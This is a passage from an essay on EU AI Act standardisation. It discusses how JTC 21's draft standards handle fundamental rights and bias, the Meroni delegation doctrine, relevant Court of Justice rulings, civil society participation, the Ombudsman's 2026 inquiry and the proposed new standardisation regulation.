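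The proposal by Laux and colleagues would make it harder for a provider to publish only its most flattering measure. It would also give courts comparable statistics while leaving the legal judgement to them. But an applicant needs time and expertise to use such a report, and an employer may simply buy the cheapest tool. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond the Act's reporting duties. Since harmonised standards are voluntary, a provider that disliked the extra disclosure could try to show compliance another way.

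*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) argues for bringing rights into standards. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's standards commission on AI, argues that rights cases depend on their individual facts, while companies need to know in advance what the law requires. Standards can help companies work out which rights a system might affect and how to reduce the risk. But Ho-Dac agrees with Gornet and Maxwell that the law should set acceptable levels of infringement.

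Ho-Dac suggests a separate standard on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. JTC 21 has such a project, which was at the pre-draft stage in October 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from some organisations that use high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies and private companies providing public services. An ordinary private employer using recruitment software does not have to do one.

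Goodman would rely less on standards and more on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Regulators could build up conventions from real cases. A public authority would be involved when difficult choices come up, but only for the companies that take part.

### The 2026 drafts

Laux and colleagues predicted that standards bodies would avoid hard normative questions, based on the record of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO first planned its social responsibility standard, ISO 26000, as a document that organisations could be certified against. An advisory group objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, so ISO published guidance that cannot be used for certification. Its 2021 technical report on bias in AI describes ways to measure fairness but does not define it. CEN and CENELEC would find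 it harder to issue only guidance, because their standards must be verifiable.

JTC 21 finalised a draft standard on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission took an active part in working-group discussions, especially those about fundamental rights.

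The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was published in May and covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set the criteria for interference with rights, but it is informative, meaning it contains no binding requirements.

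The draft weakens Gornet and Maxwell's premise that harmonised standards will always aim to set thresholds, and on this point the drafters have roughly followed their recommendation. But the draft also supports the warning from Laux and colleagues. One recruitment company could accept a 5% gap between men's and women's scores and another a 25% gap, and both might follow the process correctly. An authority could still challenge the second company's criteria, but it could not cite a number from the standard. The text may change after the enquiry.

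A draft standard on bias followed in November 2026. According to the abstract published by the German standards institute DIN, it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. Its scope includes bias that the provider and the organisation using the system have specified as unwanted. The drafters have therefore defined the problem at least partly by what the companies object to, which may differ from what a rejected applicant or a court would object to.

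## Should private standards bodies write these rules?

The committee drafting the standard on bias has to decide whose objections count. Two private organisations run the committee, and many critics think it should not make that decision for the whole EU. They argue that harmonised standards are formally voluntary but close to binding in practice, and that writing them involves choices about values as well as engineering. If so, the committee exercises public power, and critics object that elected politicians cannot control it, few of the people affected can take part, and courts can hardly review the result.

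### How voluntary the standards are

In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft AI Act, although its text mentioned neither. They expected "the real rule-making" to happen in standardisation. Providers need not follow the standards, but essential requirements are often too general to apply directly. Under the 2021 draft, even a provider that did not follow the relevant standards had to take them into account.

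Harmonised standards constrain governments more than companies. Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, points out in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence* that member states must accept every high-risk system that conforms to them. If the standard on bias turned out to be weak and Spain required hiring software to pass a stricter test before sale, the Commission could bring infringement proceedings against Spain.

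The claim that standards are nearly binding is therefore strongest for governments. It probably holds for small providers too, since few can afford to defend their own interpretation of the Act. A large developer with its own lawyers and test engineers has more choice. For now the effect is small, because only one standard has been cited and the high-risk duties don't apply for another year.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that ordinary safety standards also involve value choices, because someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, often on uncertain evidence. Critics therefore need to explain why using private standards would be illegitimate for AI when the EU has used them for toys and lifts. They argue that the AI Act involves a much broader range of rights, which makes the choices harder to treat as engineering questions.

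JTC 21's draft on risk management leaves each provider to decide which risks are acceptable, which gives the committee less power than critics feared. But the provider is also a private organisation, and it has a financial interest in selling the product.

The concern grows if AI-specific notified bodies are never needed, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius forecast. A private committee would then write the rules for biometric systems, and providers would check their own compliance. The forecast remains untested while most of the standards are missing.

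### Delegation and the Meroni doctrine

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act might plant "a constitutional bomb" under the New Legislative Framework (NLF). They were referring to the Meroni doctrine, which limits the powers that EU institutions can hand to other bodies.

The Meroni doctrine comes from two 1958 judgments. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution cannot delegate more power than it has, and that the body receiving the power must meet the same duties the institution would have had, such as giving reasons for its decisions. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can review against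 objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because that would let the other body make policy.

Working out how to measure a program's error rate would probably count as executive work, but deciding how many wrongful rejections are acceptable looks much more like policy. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the NLF's constitutionality depends on standards bodies being private organisations outside the courts' control. If courts start treating these bodies as rule-makers, the system risks becoming an unlawful delegation of the Commission's power.

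The risk depends on how closely Commission officials examine each standard. If they examine the content and refuse bad standards, the Commission keeps its power, and CEN and CENELEC only prepare its decision. If they merely check the paperwork, the discretion lies with these private bodies. Ebers thought the second was closer to the truth. The Commission's 2016 guide to product law gave the standards organisations "entire responsibility" for technical content, and explained that EU law had no procedure for public authorities to verify it systematically.

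No court has held that harmonised standards breach the Meroni doctrine.

### Three rulings by the Court of Justice

In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings challenged DVGW, a German gas and water industry association, for withdrawing the certificate for its fittings. German law presumed that fittings with a DVGW certificate complied with national rules, and fittings without one were very hard to sell. The Court held that in these circumstances the EU's rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW, even though it was a private body.

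The ruling showed that being private does not always exempt a standards body from EU law. But the case concerned a national association and a barrier to trade, and the Court did not decide who may write standards for EU legislation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also note that the Court did not go as far as its Advocate General (the adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), who had put more weight on the danger of public rule-making passing to private bodies.

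*James Elliott* (2016) involved a harmonised standard for crushed rock. An Irish builder had used rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building was damaged. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It relied on the Commission's control of the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of the quality the contract required.

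The Court did not say whether it could annul a harmonised standard, and Ebers considers annulment unlikely. Since the standard remains a private document, a claimant could challenge only the Commission's decision to publish its reference, and Ebers expects judges to look for formal errors in that decision rather than reconsider the standard's content. Ebers may be too pessimistic if the Commission now examines the content, because judges would then have a substantive assessment to review. Even then, a rejected job applicant would find it hard to bring such a case.

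Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including the one on chemistry sets, and the Commission refused. National standards bodies own the copyright in such documents and, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, usually charge a few hundred euros for each. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court annulled the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read standards that form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

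The ruling covers finished standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, which would show who had shaped a standard.

None of these rulings struck down the EU's use of harmonised standards. *James Elliott* strengthens the claim that standards are more than private advice, but the Court also described a system in which the Commission stays in charge.

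### Who takes part

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standardisation, requires the standards organisations to encourage and facilitate participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. Four EU-funded associations represent these interests in JTC 21. Ebers objects that such groups can read documents, comment and propose text, but cannot vote. If CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard, the groups may have had no part in writing it. Participation is also expensive because committees meet all over Europe, often charge a fee and may take years to finish a standard.

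Galvagna (2023) studied these barriers for the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Inclusive AI governance*. She analysed the legislation, interviewed members of JTC 21's working groups and other standards experts, and gathered the views of civil society organisations through interviews, workshops and polls. Most of the experts described barriers to meaningful participation as prohibitive, citing the time involved, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. Most working group members were company employees whom national standards bodies had sent as delegates.

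The study's sample was too small to show how widespread each barrier is. Galvagna had difficulty finding interviewees because JTC 21 did not generally publish its experts' names, which is evidence of opacity. Few participants in the civil society workshop knew enough about standardisation to contribute with confidence. Galvagna recommended funding more groups and creating a central hub to support them, but doubted that wider participation would be enough. A consumer group on the committee can object to a bad interpretation of the law, but it has no more authority than a company to say what the law means.

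Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has since made the same complaint, calling AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". In a 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

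This figure does not settle the dispute. Outsiders cannot consult the internal platform that holds the results, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company that pays an engineer to work on standards full time can draft far more text than a charity whose expert attends once a month.

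There is better evidence that civil society has a real presence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Outside these official associations, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also take part. But the associations' EU grants have to cover all their standards work, not just AI. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, and the Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

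Pressure to finish quickly may reduce outsiders' influence. ETUC reported that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that let them publish delayed AI standards after a successful enquiry, without the separate formal vote, and assigned small groups of experts to finish some of the drafts. These measures help providers who need standards before December 2027, but they also give outsiders fewer chances to catch a bad compromise.

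### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the drafters' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025).

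The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that it could not share membership lists and minutes widely because of data protection and copyright, and that anyone interested could apply to join the work through a national standards body. In its 2026 reply, the Commission also argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to a draft, since a draft is not yet part of EU law. It considered itself obliged to refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

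The distinction between a draft and a finished rule is reasonable in law, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants to change the rule. People can read the Commission's legislative proposals while politicians are still debating them. Anyone can comment on the complete draft of a standard during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its compromises, and outsiders cannot see who asked for them.

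The Commission described its own role in more detail than was available to Ebers. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and how they fitted together. The Commission has also decided to use its own experts for the final assessment instead of the outside consultants that Pouget described in 2023.

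According to the same reply, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law or the request, but it "is not empowered to interfere" in technical content that meets both. Many different standards might meet a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy, and CEN and CENELEC would then choose among them.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work substantively, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use its influence to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked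 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

This is a substantial point in the Commission's favour, because the Meroni objection is much weaker if the Commission's review is real. But an Ombudsman examines how an institution behaves and cannot rule on whether a system of delegation is lawful, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

### Technical knowledge and political authority

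The Commission says industry has a central role because companies hold much of the specialised knowledge needed to translate the law into technical specifications, and because they are the main users of those specifications. A committee without companies might demand tests that nobody can carry out. In 2026 Mueller and Yoo called private standards the best attainable option.

Whether private bodies should write these rules depends on the alternatives. Private standards are probably better than leaving each provider to decide for itself what "effectively" means in the Act, and standards bodies can draw on more engineering experience than a parliamentary committee. But knowing how to measure errors does not give an engineer the authority to decide who should bear them, and the companies that know the most often have the most to gain from lenient rules. Industry's expertise is a good reason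 to give it a large part in writing test methods, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the passing score.

Ebers proposes, roughly, that legislators settle the fundamental ethical and legal questions through the ordinary legislative procedure, after a public debate, and make the answers binding. Standards bodies would then work out the details for specific applications. Because even these standards could have large social effects, Ebers also suggests giving societal groups votes, rights of appeal and free access to the documents.

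EU legislators have already set limits themselves in some product laws. Galvagna mentions the law on watercraft, in which they set maximum noise levels in decibels and left the technical work to standards bodies. Fairness is harder to put into a single number, and politicians may disagree about it as much as engineers do. Legislators left "appropriate" and "acceptable" undefined in both the Act and its 2026 amendment.

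Common specifications are a partial solution, because the Commission can adopt them without waiting for new legislation. The Commission is a public institution that answers to Parliament, though it is less directly accountable than Parliament. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Galvagna also suggests a public benchmarking institute, which could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

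### The proposed standardisation regulation

Under the 2012 regulation, Parliament or a member state can object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the law, but neither can veto it. The Commission decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it.

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission aims to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and allow interim results to help companies show that they comply. Other standards organisations could contribute, and the EU could make wider use of technical specifications from outside the system. Adach (2026), in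 *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe.

Clearer rules on common specifications would partly answer the objection about delegation, because the Commission could step in more easily when private bodies fail. The effect on participation is less certain. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would increase the representation of smaller companies. That would help a start-up that sells hiring software, but it might not help the people the software screens. Bringing in other standards organisations could widen the range of expertise, or it might just give campaigners more private bodies to follow.

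In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC supports focused amendments rather than an overhaul. It says that standards should follow political decisions and that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, using a permanent multidisciplinary team instead of outside consultants. For AI, the Commission already goes some way towards this by using its own experts.

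None of the reported changes would give Parliament a veto or give civil society groups a vote. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, and could add either power.
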